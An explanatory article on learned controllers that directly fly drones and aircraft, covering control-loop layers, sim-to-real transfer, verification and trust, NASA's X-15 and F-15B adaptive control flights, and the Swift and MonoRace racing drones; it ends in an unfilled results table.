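# Learned controllers in direct control of aircraft, drones and cars: performance, verification and trust

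## What it means to let a learned controller fly or drive

A learned controller is a program that turns measurements of a vehicle's motion into commands for the vehicle, using behaviour acquired through training rather than equations an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the output serves some purpose. Researchers also call such a function a policy. Flight-control engineers took up neural networks in the 1990s, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026). Learned controllers have since raced drones, flown fighter aircraft and steered cars on public roads.

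Airliners, drones and antilock brakes have long depended on software that acts faster than a person could, and engineers have methods, starting from equations, for showing that such software is safe enough to use. A trained network has no equations that a reader could follow from the network's purpose to its commands, so the case for giving it authority has to rest on other evidence and on where it sits in the vehicle's control system.

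### From an instruction to a motor

Nearly all vehicle control works by feedback. A controller measures the difference between a desired value and the actual one, called the error, issues a command that should shrink it, and repeats. The simplest version multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, to get the command. A common extension, the PID controller, adds two terms, one for the error accumulated so far and one for how fast the error is changing.

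Vehicles stack several such loops. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the stack for spacecraft, and the same order fits most machines that move. An operator states an intent, and a planner breaks it into tasks. A guidance layer turns the tasks into waypoints, and a trajectory layer turns the waypoints into desired positions or attitudes (orientations). A low-level controller then turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. Engineers call the lowest, fastest loop the inner loop.

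PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show how PX4, an open-source autopilot common on research drones, turns an instruction to move into motor commands. Suppose a quadcopter is told to move two metres to the right. The position controller multiplies the two-metre error by a gain to get a sideways velocity command, up to a fixed cap. The velocity controller, a PID, uses the difference between the commanded and actual velocity to set a desired acceleration. A quadcopter must tilt to accelerate sideways, so the software converts the acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust; 2 m/s² sideways takes a tilt of about 11.5 degrees. The attitude controller compares that tilt with the current one and commands a rotation rate. The rate controller compares that rate with the gyroscope's reading and commands a turning force. Control allocation then divides the thrust and turning force among the four motors. A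 state estimator supplies the controllers with position, velocity and attitude inferred from the sensors.

Control loops closer to the motors run faster. Santoro, in *Control Systems for Multi-rotors*, puts the rate loop at roughly 200 to 500 cycles a second. He explains that it cannot work alone because if a disturbance tips the drone ten degrees and then stops, the drone is no longer rotating, so the rate loop registers no error and the drone stays tilted. The attitude loop detects the tilt. Most inertial sensors on a PX4 drone take 1,000 samples a second, and their drivers pass on combined readings 250 times a second. The navigator, which handles waypoints, runs much more slowly. A human pilot can enter commands partway down the chain of loops. In the altitude-hold mode of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the software reads the roll and pitch sticks as lean angles, the yaw stick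 as a rotation rate and the throttle as a climb rate, according to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes one such program, which NASA flew on a modified F/A-18 fighter in 2010. A reference model first converts the stick movement into the motion a pilot would expect from it. The program then solves the aircraft's equations of motion backwards to find the surface positions that would produce that motion. Because the equations never match the aircraft exactly, a compensator corrects the remaining error. Filters keep structural vibration out of the control loop. The program updated 80 times a second for pitch and roll and 40 times a second for yaw. An autopilot, one level above, supplies the pitch angles and throttle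 settings that hold an altitude and a speed.

Cars follow a similar pattern with different names. A route planner picks the roads, a behaviour layer decides when to change lanes or yield, and a trajectory planner draws a path with a speed at each point, typically ten or twenty times a second. A tracking controller turns the path into a steering angle and an acceleration, perhaps fifty to a hundred times a second, and faster loops inside the steering motor and brake unit carry those out. A car that misses a tenth of a second of commands mostly keeps moving as it was, but a quadcopter tolerates gaps less well because it tips over without constant corrections to its motors.

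### Where the learned part can sit

A network can act at almost any level of this chain. It can choose the manoeuvre (change lanes, climb, turn toward a target) and leave the rest to conventional code. It can set the path or the velocity. It can set rotation rates and total thrust, which leaves only the inner loop below it. It can command motors, surfaces, steering and brakes directly. It can also just adjust the gains of a conventional controller.

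A network inside a conventional controller can also estimate the vehicle's physics instead of issuing commands. Emami and colleagues write the vehicle's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the command, and f and g describe the physics. If the designer wants the motion ẋ_d, the command is u = g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f). In indirect neural control, the network estimates the unknown parts of f and g and an ordinary formula produces u, whereas in direct neural control the network produces u itself.

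The choice of layer has measurable effects. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compares three kinds of network trained for the same drone. They had the same inputs and architecture and differed only in their output: a velocity, a total thrust with rotation rates, or the thrust of each rotor. The networks were tested in a simulator identical to the training one, then in a more accurate simulator with a 20-millisecond delay, then on a real drone. The paper also compares them with a conventional model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves for the best next commands using equations of the drone's motion.

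| What the controller commands | Matched simulator | Mismatched simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (learned) | 198 cm | 177 cm | 201 cm |
| Thrust and rotation rates (learned) | 12 cm | 15 cm | 53 cm |
| Single rotors (learned) | 9 cm | crash | not flown |
| Thrust and rotation rates (conventional) | 4 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm |

The figures give average distance from the intended path on the fastest racing trajectory of each test. Direct command of the rotors was the most accurate learned option when the simulator was right, but the first to fail when it was wrong. A wireless delay of 60 milliseconds made it unusable on the real drone. Simulator errors barely affected the velocity networks, but these flew two metres off the path throughout, because velocity commands do not reflect the drone's physical limits. The conventional controller was more accurate than every learned one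 in the table, though it also ran at 100 cycles a second against their 50. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the network nevertheless flew manoeuvres that were not in its training, at more than 45 km/h, about three times as fast as earlier learned quadcopter controllers.

A network at one of the higher layers in the table can still be dangerous, because the inner loop tracks a bad path as accurately as a good one. Conventional code beneath the network protects against bad motor commands but not against a decision to turn into traffic.

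The delay that grounded the single-rotor networks came from their set-up and is not inherent to the approach. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) ran their network on the drone's own microcontroller, so no motor command had to cross a link. The network replaces PX4's whole chain from position error to motor command. It takes 15 numbers (position error, orientation, velocity and rotation rate), passes them through layers of 64 and 32 units, and puts out four motor commands, which works out to about 3,200 trained weights. According to PX4's *Neural Network Control*, PX4 now offers two such modules, both labelled experimental: one for people who train their own networks, and a pre-trained one meant to fly various quadcopters without retraining.

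### Training in a simulator

Most of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the program receives the state of the vehicle (or an observation, the part of the state its sensors can measure), issues an action, and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count for less.

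Kaufmann and colleagues trained their drone with a reward that was negative at every step. The penalty grew with the squared distance from the intended path, and a smaller penalty applied to commands that strayed from the reference ones. A crash subtracted a further 500 points and ended the attempt. The discount factor γ was 0.98 at 50 steps a second, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 36 percent of its full value in the sum, and one three seconds ahead for about 5 percent. Such a sum penalizes crashes but does not forbid them, so how reliably the finished network avoids them depends on the size of the penalty, the situations that came up in training and how well the search went.

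Each of their networks trained for 50 million steps. At 50 steps a second, that is about 278 hours of flying, much of it bad, so training takes place in a simulator that runs fifty drones at once. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Because the engineers discard the critic after training, it can use facts that the flying network will never have, such as the drone's exact mass.

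After training, the weights usually stop changing. Hobbs and colleagues describe the trained network as typically "static and deterministic", with the same output for identical observations. Some controllers, including ones NASA has worked with, keep adapting in flight. Freezing the weights makes a network repeatable and lets engineers test the same network they will fly. But repeatability is little guide to how the network will respond to observations they did not test, and real sensors almost never repeat a reading exactly.

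### The reality gap and domain randomization

A real vehicle will not behave exactly as it does in simulation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and trace it to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. For example, a motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which sags under load and with age. Few simulators model any of this, so a controller trained to fly at the limit can command more force than the real motors can deliver.

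Training makes such errors worse than they look, because an optimiser searches for whatever scores well, and some behaviour scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore separate the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| between a particular policy π's expected total reward in simulation and in the world. Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but an imperfect one is good enough if the policy performs about equally well in both.

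Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a network trained in simulation for a real vehicle. Engineers vary the simulator's physical parameters between practice runs so that the network must learn to control a range of vehicles, not just one. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) credits Sadeghi and Levine with an early use for real-world navigation in 2017, and compares the method to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Kaufmann and colleagues varied the drone's mass and inertia by up to 30 percent in either direction and its drag from zero to double the measured value.

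Varying parameters during training protects a controller only against differences in the parameters someone thought to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, applies this limit even to adaptive versions of the method, which widen or narrow the ranges as training goes on. The parameters Kaufmann and colleagues varied included mass, inertia, gravity and drag, but not delay, which is what kept the single-rotor networks on the ground. With variation, those networks also learned more slowly and ended up performing noticeably worse in simulation than they did without it.

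Hegre and colleagues report a milder case. Their drone followed a square path in reality much as it had in simulation, but its motor commands varied more than the simulator had predicted. They suspect that the simulator used the wrong value for how quickly the motors respond. Measuring only the path would not have revealed this difference.

### What a person can supervise at machine speed

Hegre and colleagues' network runs each time the drone publishes a new rotation rate, 650 times a second, and the whole calculation takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The racing network that commands motors directly runs at 500 hertz, or once every two milliseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to what they see. In that time the racing network sends 125 commands to the motors, and at 45 km/h the drone covers three metres. A supervisor can judge where the vehicle is going and can take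 over or shut the controller off, but no one can approve or veto individual commands.

A conventional controller, such as a PID loop running at 400 cycles a second, also produces outputs too quickly for a person to review each one. Engineers therefore review the controller beforehand and rely on that review instead of live supervision.

### What engineers know about a conventional controller

The review relies first on a model, a set of equations for how the vehicle responds, from which the designer derives the controller. The model also gives the stability margins, which measure how wrong the equations can be before the feedback loop amplifies errors instead of shrinking them. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could grow before that happens. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle. A delay of τ seconds at a frequency of ω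 radians a second adds a lag of ωτ, so at 5 radians a second one extra 0.0125-second frame on the F/A-18 would use up about 3.6 degrees of phase margin. Miller's team treated a phase margin of 40 degrees or more, confirmed in flight, as more than sufficient.

Miller states that linear margins guarantee nothing about a nonlinear aircraft, but engineers use them because an aircraft behaves almost linearly close to a steady condition. Margins are also useful because a mismatch between prediction and flight can help identify its cause. In flight, the F/A-18's pitch response was weaker than predicted by a nearly constant factor, but its timing was almost exactly as predicted. The likely cause was a tail surface about 10 to 20 percent less effective than the simulator assumed, and the equations showed that this difference slightly improved most of the margins.

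Engineers can also trace the code to its purpose. One requirement, for example, is that a small fixed-wing aircraft should respond to roll commands in the same way at any speed. The rolling force from an aileron grows with the square of the airspeed V, so the deflection needed for a given force shrinks as 1/V². PX4 therefore multiplies the relevant command by (V₀/V)², where V₀ is the airspeed at which the controller was tuned. For a controller tuned at 20 m/s, the factor at 25 m/s is 0.64. An inspector can follow the requirement through the physics to the line of code, and can test that line alone.

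A trained network keeps some of this. Its designers have a model, the simulator, but no derivation leads from it to the weights. They can measure the loop's margins around one steady condition, but the network may respond quite differently under slightly different conditions. Its main loss is traceability. An engineer can verify the code that multiplies and adds the weights, but that code would be just as correct with weights that crash the drone. In Hegre and colleagues' network, no small, identifiable group of the 3,200 weights implements a speed limit.

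Other ways of assuring that a learned controller is safe are also still limited. Emami and colleagues write that a solid mathematical basis for stability has "often remained out of reach" for controllers in which a single network does the whole job without a model. Hobbs and colleagues judge that formal verification, the mathematical proof of a property for all inputs in some range, still works only for small problems over short times. Relying on testing alone is worse, because ruling out very rare failures takes impractically long. If a system runs n hours without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control systems. The paper's alternative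 is run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system watches the controller and overrides it near a safety limit.

### Warranted trust and felt trust

Warranted trust is reliance that matches the evidence of what a system can do, while felt trust is how confident its users are. The two often agree. For example, F/A-18 pilots complained that pitch felt sluggish, and measurements confirmed it. But a pilot's impression comes only from the flights that pilot has made. Five smooth hours can make a pilot much more confident, but by the arithmetic above they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.6 per hour.

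Operators can also trust a system less than it deserves. Hobbs and colleagues (the 2026 spacecraft group) describe a "trust gap" in which operators distrust learned controllers because developers have tested them too little, and therefore don't allow much further testing. They propose making the tests more realistic in stages, from simulation to the real processor to real sensors and actuators, with the controller's decisions feeding back into the vehicle's motion at every stage.

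Four questions help determine how much to trust a particular controller: what it gained over the controller it replaced, at which layer it acted, what its makers proved and what they only tested, and what limited the damage if it failed. Hegre and colleagues' drone is a small example. The gains were convenience for researchers and low delay, and they claim no improvement in tracking over PX4's own controllers. The network acted at every layer from position error down to the motors. They proved nothing about its stability and showed one drone flying a square indoors, with an external camera system supplying its position. In case the network failed, the operator could switch back at any moment to PX4's conventional controllers, which also handled takeoff and landing.

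## NASA's experiments with controllers that adapt in flight

Some controllers that NASA has flown kept changing in the air, unlike Hegre and colleagues' frozen network. On the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, a system with no neural network adjusted one gain for each axis of rotation. On a modified F-15B in the 2000s, three small neural networks adjusted a total of 23 weights. Engineers built both systems for conditions in which a fixed controller might no longer suit the aircraft, but both caused problems by raising their own gain.

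### How the X-15 set its own gain

The X-15 rocket plane launched from a B-52 at about 45,000 feet and climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for control surfaces to push against. Its controller's gain, which sets how strongly the control surfaces respond to the aircraft's motion, therefore had to be much higher in thin air than in thick air. Two of the three X-15s had conventional dampers with fixed gains. The third carried the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain in flight and made 65 flights from December 1961. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96's designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics beforehand, and the system set its gain without airspeed or altitude readings.

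The MH-96 was a rate controller: the pilot's stick set the desired rotation rate, and the tail surfaces produced it. As with PX4's airspeed scaling, a constant response requires a gain that falls as the surfaces become more effective. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain how the MH-96 achieved this without measuring effectiveness:

1. The system raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, at a frequency the engineers knew in advance. NASA called this the critical gain.
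2. A filter passed only oscillations near that frequency.
3. A rectifier turned their amplitude into a voltage, and the system compared it with a fixed reference.
4. If the amplitude was above the reference, motors turned the gain down. If it was below, they turned the gain up.

The adaptive controller's high gain helped most during re-entry, when it damped out the aircraft's swings before the air thickened. The fixed-gain X-15s were often still oscillating when the g-forces built up. In NASA's report, an X-15 pilot calls the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in re-entry and above the atmosphere. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about equally.

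The system was vulnerable because the gain depended entirely on the size of one small oscillation. Turbulence, electrical noise and quick stick movements all contain some motion at the filter's frequency, so they lowered the gain even when nothing was wrong with the loop. Pilots rarely noticed, because the aircraft flew acceptably even at minimum gain. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation, which made the gain rise past critical. The oscillation then grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, 26 degrees a second, and continued at that size in what engineers call a limit cycle.

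A control surface already moving at its maximum rate cannot respond to further commands. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when commands in one axis moved them at their maximum rate, the aircraft lost control of the other axis. This made it briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights before the accident.

### The accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on a mission planned to reach 250,000 feet. The adaptive controller's gain was first too low and then too high.

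Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc. NASA had not required environmental testing of such equipment because it did not count as flight-critical. The arcing put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, and the noise lowered the MH-96's gains.

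Low gain would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but above it the X-15 steered with small rockets called reaction controls. To save fuel, the MH-96 armed these rockets when the average gain rose above 90 percent and disarmed them when it fell below 60 percent, since high gain normally meant thin air. Because the noise lowered the gain, Adams had no automatic rocket control for most of his time above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed this. Engineers had already met this problem in development, when a sharp stick input could lower the gain enough to disconnect the rockets. They had filtered the pilot's inputs and made the logic tolerate short dips in gain, but this dip lasted longer than the logic allowed.

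Adams switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. Thompson and Welsh believe that he misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and steered the nose away from the flight path. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was travelling sideways, and it entered a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts its speed near Mach 5 when control was lost.

During the spin, the pilot's large commands and the high rotation rates masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gain, so all the gains climbed to maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. The rapidly thickening air lowered the critical gain, but the actual pitch gain stayed high. Seven seconds later a limit cycle began. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum rate, and Adams had no effective control or damping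 in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, at around 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

Adams could have lowered the gain by hand or disengaged the MH-96. Thompson and Welsh note that nothing in the cockpit showed a fault in the system, and that the motion and g-forces were severe. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the manual rockets but forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Instead, ground control had told Adams several times that he was looking good.

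It is less clear how much adaptation itself was to blame. Thompson and Welsh write that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the saturation. They still hold the adaptive feature partly responsible, because in theory it was supposed to work despite such compromises. The sequence of events supports them, since a gain scheduled from measured flight conditions should have come down in the dive regardless of stick movement. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

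### Two ways for a network to adapt

Burken, Hanson and colleagues write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that research on adaptive control dwindled after the crash. NASA and Boeing returned to it in 1999 with the Intelligent Flight Control System, a ten-year programme on a modified F-15B. The goal was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

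The programme began with indirect adaptation, in which a neural network only estimates the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pre-trained networks flew in 1999, followed in 2003 by networks that learned in flight, but according to Emami and colleagues, the flight controls never made full use of the estimates in flight. From 2006 the team flew direct adaptation, in which the network adds a correction to the command without identifying what has changed in the aircraft.

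The direct system started from a simplified model of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu. Here x is the aircraft's state, u the positions of the control surfaces, A the aerodynamics of the airframe and B the effect of the surfaces. Solving for u gives the dynamic-inversion equation:

u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax), with ẋ_c = ẋ_ref + U_dd − U_ad

The commanded acceleration ẋ_c combines the acceleration the pilot should feel (ẋ_ref), a PID correction (U_dd) and the network's correction (U_ad). The network is just a weighted sum, U_ad = Wᵀφ, where φ is a list of inputs such as the pilot's command and the angle of attack. Its weights change by the rule:

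Ẇ = −G(Zφ + L|Z|W)

Z is the learning signal, which combines the tracking error with its integral and its rate of change. G sets the speed of learning, and the L term keeps the weights from growing too large. For example, a jammed tail surface might halve the aircraft's response to a pitch command. While the aircraft lags behind a positive command, Z and φ are both positive, so the weight on that command becomes negative. The controller subtracts this negative correction, which enlarges the command and reduces the error.

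The design came with a proof that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay bounded. The proof used a Lyapunov function, here a positive quantity that falls whenever the errors are large. But a bounded error can still oscillate, and the proof did not cover how the aircraft would feel to a pilot. The team therefore added a dead zone that stopped a weight from changing when its error was small, set a fixed limit on each weight, and had the flight-critical computers monitor the network's output.

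### What the F-15B flights found

The team simulated structural damage by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, moved with angle of attack. This made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In this condition, the network clearly improved pitch tracking during formation flight, and Burken and colleagues recorded one comment that the aircraft seemed "much more predictable" with the network on.

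A jammed control surface was harder. The team locked the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, either at its trim position or 2 or 4 degrees away. Pulling the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for precise tracking:

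| Stabilator locked at | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Both pilots had rated the undamaged aircraft 2. Pilot A's rating with the network off improved from 5 to 3 between flights because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. That left less for the network to improve, but it still made the aircraft respond faster in pitch, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll by about 30 percent.

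The two ratings of 7 reflect pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it oscillating. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes froze the weights at their values from the end of each flight and varied them one at a time in a model. A weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis had distorted the roll response. Increasing a weight in the roll network would have corrected this, but that weight never grew because the roll errors were inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

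### Why fast learning acts like high gain

The update rule shows why learning speed matters so much. If one input φ stays constant and the L term is small, integrating the rule gives a contribution to the command of

−U_ad = Gφ² ∫Z dt

This is an integral controller with gain Gφ², so doubling the learning rate G doubles the gain, and doubling the input φ quadruples it. Emami and colleagues write that the usual consequences of aggressive learning include saturating the actuators and exciting motions that the model leaves out.

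The choice of network inputs on the F-15B made this worse. One input included U_dd, the PID correction, which is computed from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing the weight in one direction. Increasing the weight on U_dd has the same effect as raising the PID gains. Signals between the network and the flight computer were also delayed by four or five frames of 0.0125 seconds each, which is 14 to 18 degrees of phase lag at 5 radians per second. The delay caused errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster.

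Burken and colleagues made five changes for the later flights:

- They removed U_dd from the network's inputs and used the reference model's signals instead.
- They replaced 23 separate dead zones with one per axis, set at 2 degrees a second for roll. The old ones had let some weights adapt while others in the same axis stood still.
- They slowed learning during large inputs by dividing G by 1 + φᵀRφ, where R is a matrix of tuning constants. This stops the effective gain from growing with the square of the input.
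- They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They acknowledge that no principle guarantees this will help.
- They based the yaw network's learning on sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air.

With the stabilator locked at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees a second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7 with the revised one. The average ratings for precise tracking were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

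### Learning in operation or a frozen network

The best argument for adapting in flight is that nobody can list every way an aircraft might break. A network fixed before flight can be trained only for the kinds of damage its designers simulated, but direct adaptation needs, in principle, no information about the failure. Burken and colleagues write that jammed controls and lost aerodynamic surfaces are common in aircraft mishaps, and that some of those accidents are survivable.

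The F-15B flights support only part of this argument. Pilots rated the aircraft between 3 and 5 with a jammed stabilator and no adaptation, so those tests measured handling rather than survival. Thompson and Welsh had made a similar objection in the X-15 era. They argued that fixed gains, or gains scheduled for different flight conditions, could do most of what the adaptive system did, and that designers should demand a distinct advantage before accepting the complexity.

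Adaptation also weakens the evidence from testing. The three stabilator positions gave the aircraft practically the same dynamics in formation flight, yet Pilot B's flights ended with different weights and roll ratings of 7, 7 and 4. A test covers only the weights the controller had on that flight, and another pilot or a few more minutes of flying may produce different ones. This is one reason civil regulators are more cautious about networks that keep learning in operation than about frozen ones.

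Engineers can reduce the problem by letting only a small part of the controller change. Neural-Fly, a drone controller that researchers at Caltech published in 2022, uses a network trained beforehand on flights in various winds. In flight the network stays fixed, and only the coefficients that combine its outputs adapt to the current wind. The correction has the same form as the F-15B's Wᵀφ, but Neural-Fly's φ is learned in training, while NASA's engineers chose theirs by hand.

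Tight limits on a network's weights can prevent it from fully compensating for severe damage. On the F-15B, the main pitch weight was limited to −0.5, which allowed the network to increase a command by up to half. A jammed stabilator halves the response, so full compensation would require doubling the command. The weight reached its limit in flight, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a looser limit might have improved pitch tracking.

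## Racing drones: what direct motor control gains and what it costs

Drone racing has pitted learned controllers against expert human pilots on the same course, a test NASA's adaptive aircraft never had. In first-person-view (FPV) racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Two learned controllers have beaten champions. Swift, from the University of Zurich, won races in 2022 with a network that commanded total thrust and rotation rates, while a conventional inner loop drove the motors. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with a network that commanded the motors directly. Neither network changed in flight, though the Delft team retrained theirs between runs.

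### Swift and MonoRace

The laboratory that developed Swift had earlier compared velocity, rate and single-rotor commands on one drone, and Swift used the type that worked best on the real machine. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this choice was also practical because the inner loop beneath such a network needs only inertial readings, which a flight controller already receives at high frequency. Professional pilots fly with the same commands.

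*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift's other parts. A stereo camera tracked the drone's motion, a neural network found the gates in the image, and another learned model corrected the remaining errors. That model learned from motion capture, in which fixed cameras around a room measure a drone's true position. Swift reached about 22 m/s in a space 30 metres square, where its makers controlled the track, the hardware and the conditions. According to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, even a change in lighting hurt its performance.

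The Abu Dhabi organisers took most of that control away from the teams. They supplied the drone, a 966-gram quadcopter with one forward camera, and designed the track. They allowed no motion capture and no precise measurement of the course. The human pilots flew a drone of the same design, according to MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, the Delft laboratory's own account.

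MonoRace's controller began as a method for spacecraft. Spacecraft usually have separate systems for guidance (choosing the manoeuvre) and control (carrying it out), and engineers on the ground plan the guidance in detail. The European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team wanted one network to do both on board, and called it a guidance-and-control network. According to ESA (2025), the team first trained these networks by behavioural cloning, which means copying examples from an expert, in this case a mathematical method that computes optimal manoeuvres. The trained networks worked perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones, however much the engineers improved the model. The Delft group then switched to reinforcement learning.

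### From a camera image to four motor commands

MonoRace needs six steps to get from an image to the motors:

1. The camera takes 90 images a second. Software predicts where the gates should appear and cuts out a region around the nearest two.
2. GateNet, a neural network for images, marks the pixels that belong to a gate.
3. A conventional algorithm fits lines to the gate's edges and finds the corners where they cross.
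4. The software knows each gate's size and position, so the pattern of corners reveals where the camera must be.
5. A Kalman filter, which is the state estimator, combines these position fixes with accelerometer readings (1,000 a second) and gyroscope readings (2,000 a second).
6. The guidance-and-control network turns the estimate into four motor commands, 500 times a second.

The drone covers about 31 centimetres between images at top speed, so inertial sensors have to track its motion from one image to the next. They have to do so for longer when an image shows too few corners for a position fix. On the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 images showed enough. The filter also has to correct for the age of each image. In simulation with a 17-millisecond image delay, this correction cut the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

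The network in the last step takes 24 numbers, including the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the next gate, its rotation rates, and where the following gate is. Three layers of 64 units turn these into the motor commands. This gives the network about 10,200 trained weights, roughly three times as many as Hegre and colleagues' hovering network. It still fits on the flight controller's chip, so the motor commands do not have to cross a wireless link.

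### How the network learned the course

The Delft team trained only this last network by reinforcement learning. Guido de Croon, who supervised the team, told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training took place in a fast, simplified physics simulator. The network received the drone's state directly instead of images.

Most of the reward came from progress toward the next gate. At each time step k the network earned

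r = λ · min(dₖ₋₁ − dₖ, v_max Δt)

where d is the distance to the centre of the gate, Δt the length of the step and λ a weight. The second term caps the reward, so flying faster than v_max earns nothing extra. The team set v_max at 10 m/s for its slow, cautious networks and at 99 m/s, in effect no limit, for several fast ones. Other terms shaped how the drone flew:

- a bonus for passing a gate, and a penalty for passing it off-centre
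- a penalty for spinning quickly
- a penalty when the next gate was more than 60 degrees from the centre of the camera's view
- penalties for abrupt changes in motor commands and for very low ones
- a penalty of 10 points for a crash

The motor penalties came from experience with an early network that switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum. The switching scored well in simulation but overheated the real motors.

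Most of the competition networks were trained with a reward of one point per metre of progress, so the ten-point crash penalty cancelled only ten metres of flying. Hitting a gate also ended the practice run, so the network could earn no more points. The team added a safety margin by shrinking the gate openings in the simulator from their real width of 1.5 metres to between 40 and 55 centimetres. The simulator treated the drone as a point, so this margin had to cover the drone's width as well as errors in its estimated position. The most cautious network was trained with the smallest openings, and the fastest mostly with the largest.

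For domain randomization, the team measured the drone's parameters from high-speed flight data and varied all of them at the start of every practice run, mostly by up to 40 or 50 percent either side of the measured value. The parameters included how quickly the motors respond, which Kaufmann and colleagues had left out of their list. Motor response matters more when no inner loop corrects the result.

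The team produced several networks with different settings and named each after its best time in seconds. M23 was the most reliable and M17 won the time trial. The team made M16 by training M17 further during the competition.

### What happened against the human pilots

A race was two laps of a track with 11 gates, including a split-S, in which the drone passes through an upper gate and dives back through one directly below it. MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds and its top speed was 28.23 m/s, or about 102 km/h, according to the drone's own state estimate. The best tournament race took 16.59 seconds by the organisers' radio timing. Bahnam and colleagues believe 28.23 m/s is the fastest autonomous flight reported with everything on board, although the organiser, A2RL (2025), credits a Czech team with more than 150 km/h in a straight-line event the same weekend.

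The tournament against human pilots had eight heats. The time for heat 2 comes from Wizwand's *Drone Racing on A2RL Competition Track 2025 1.0 (Tournament)*, an online listing whose other times match those Bahnam and colleagues published.

| Heat | Round | Competitor | Time | Opponent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
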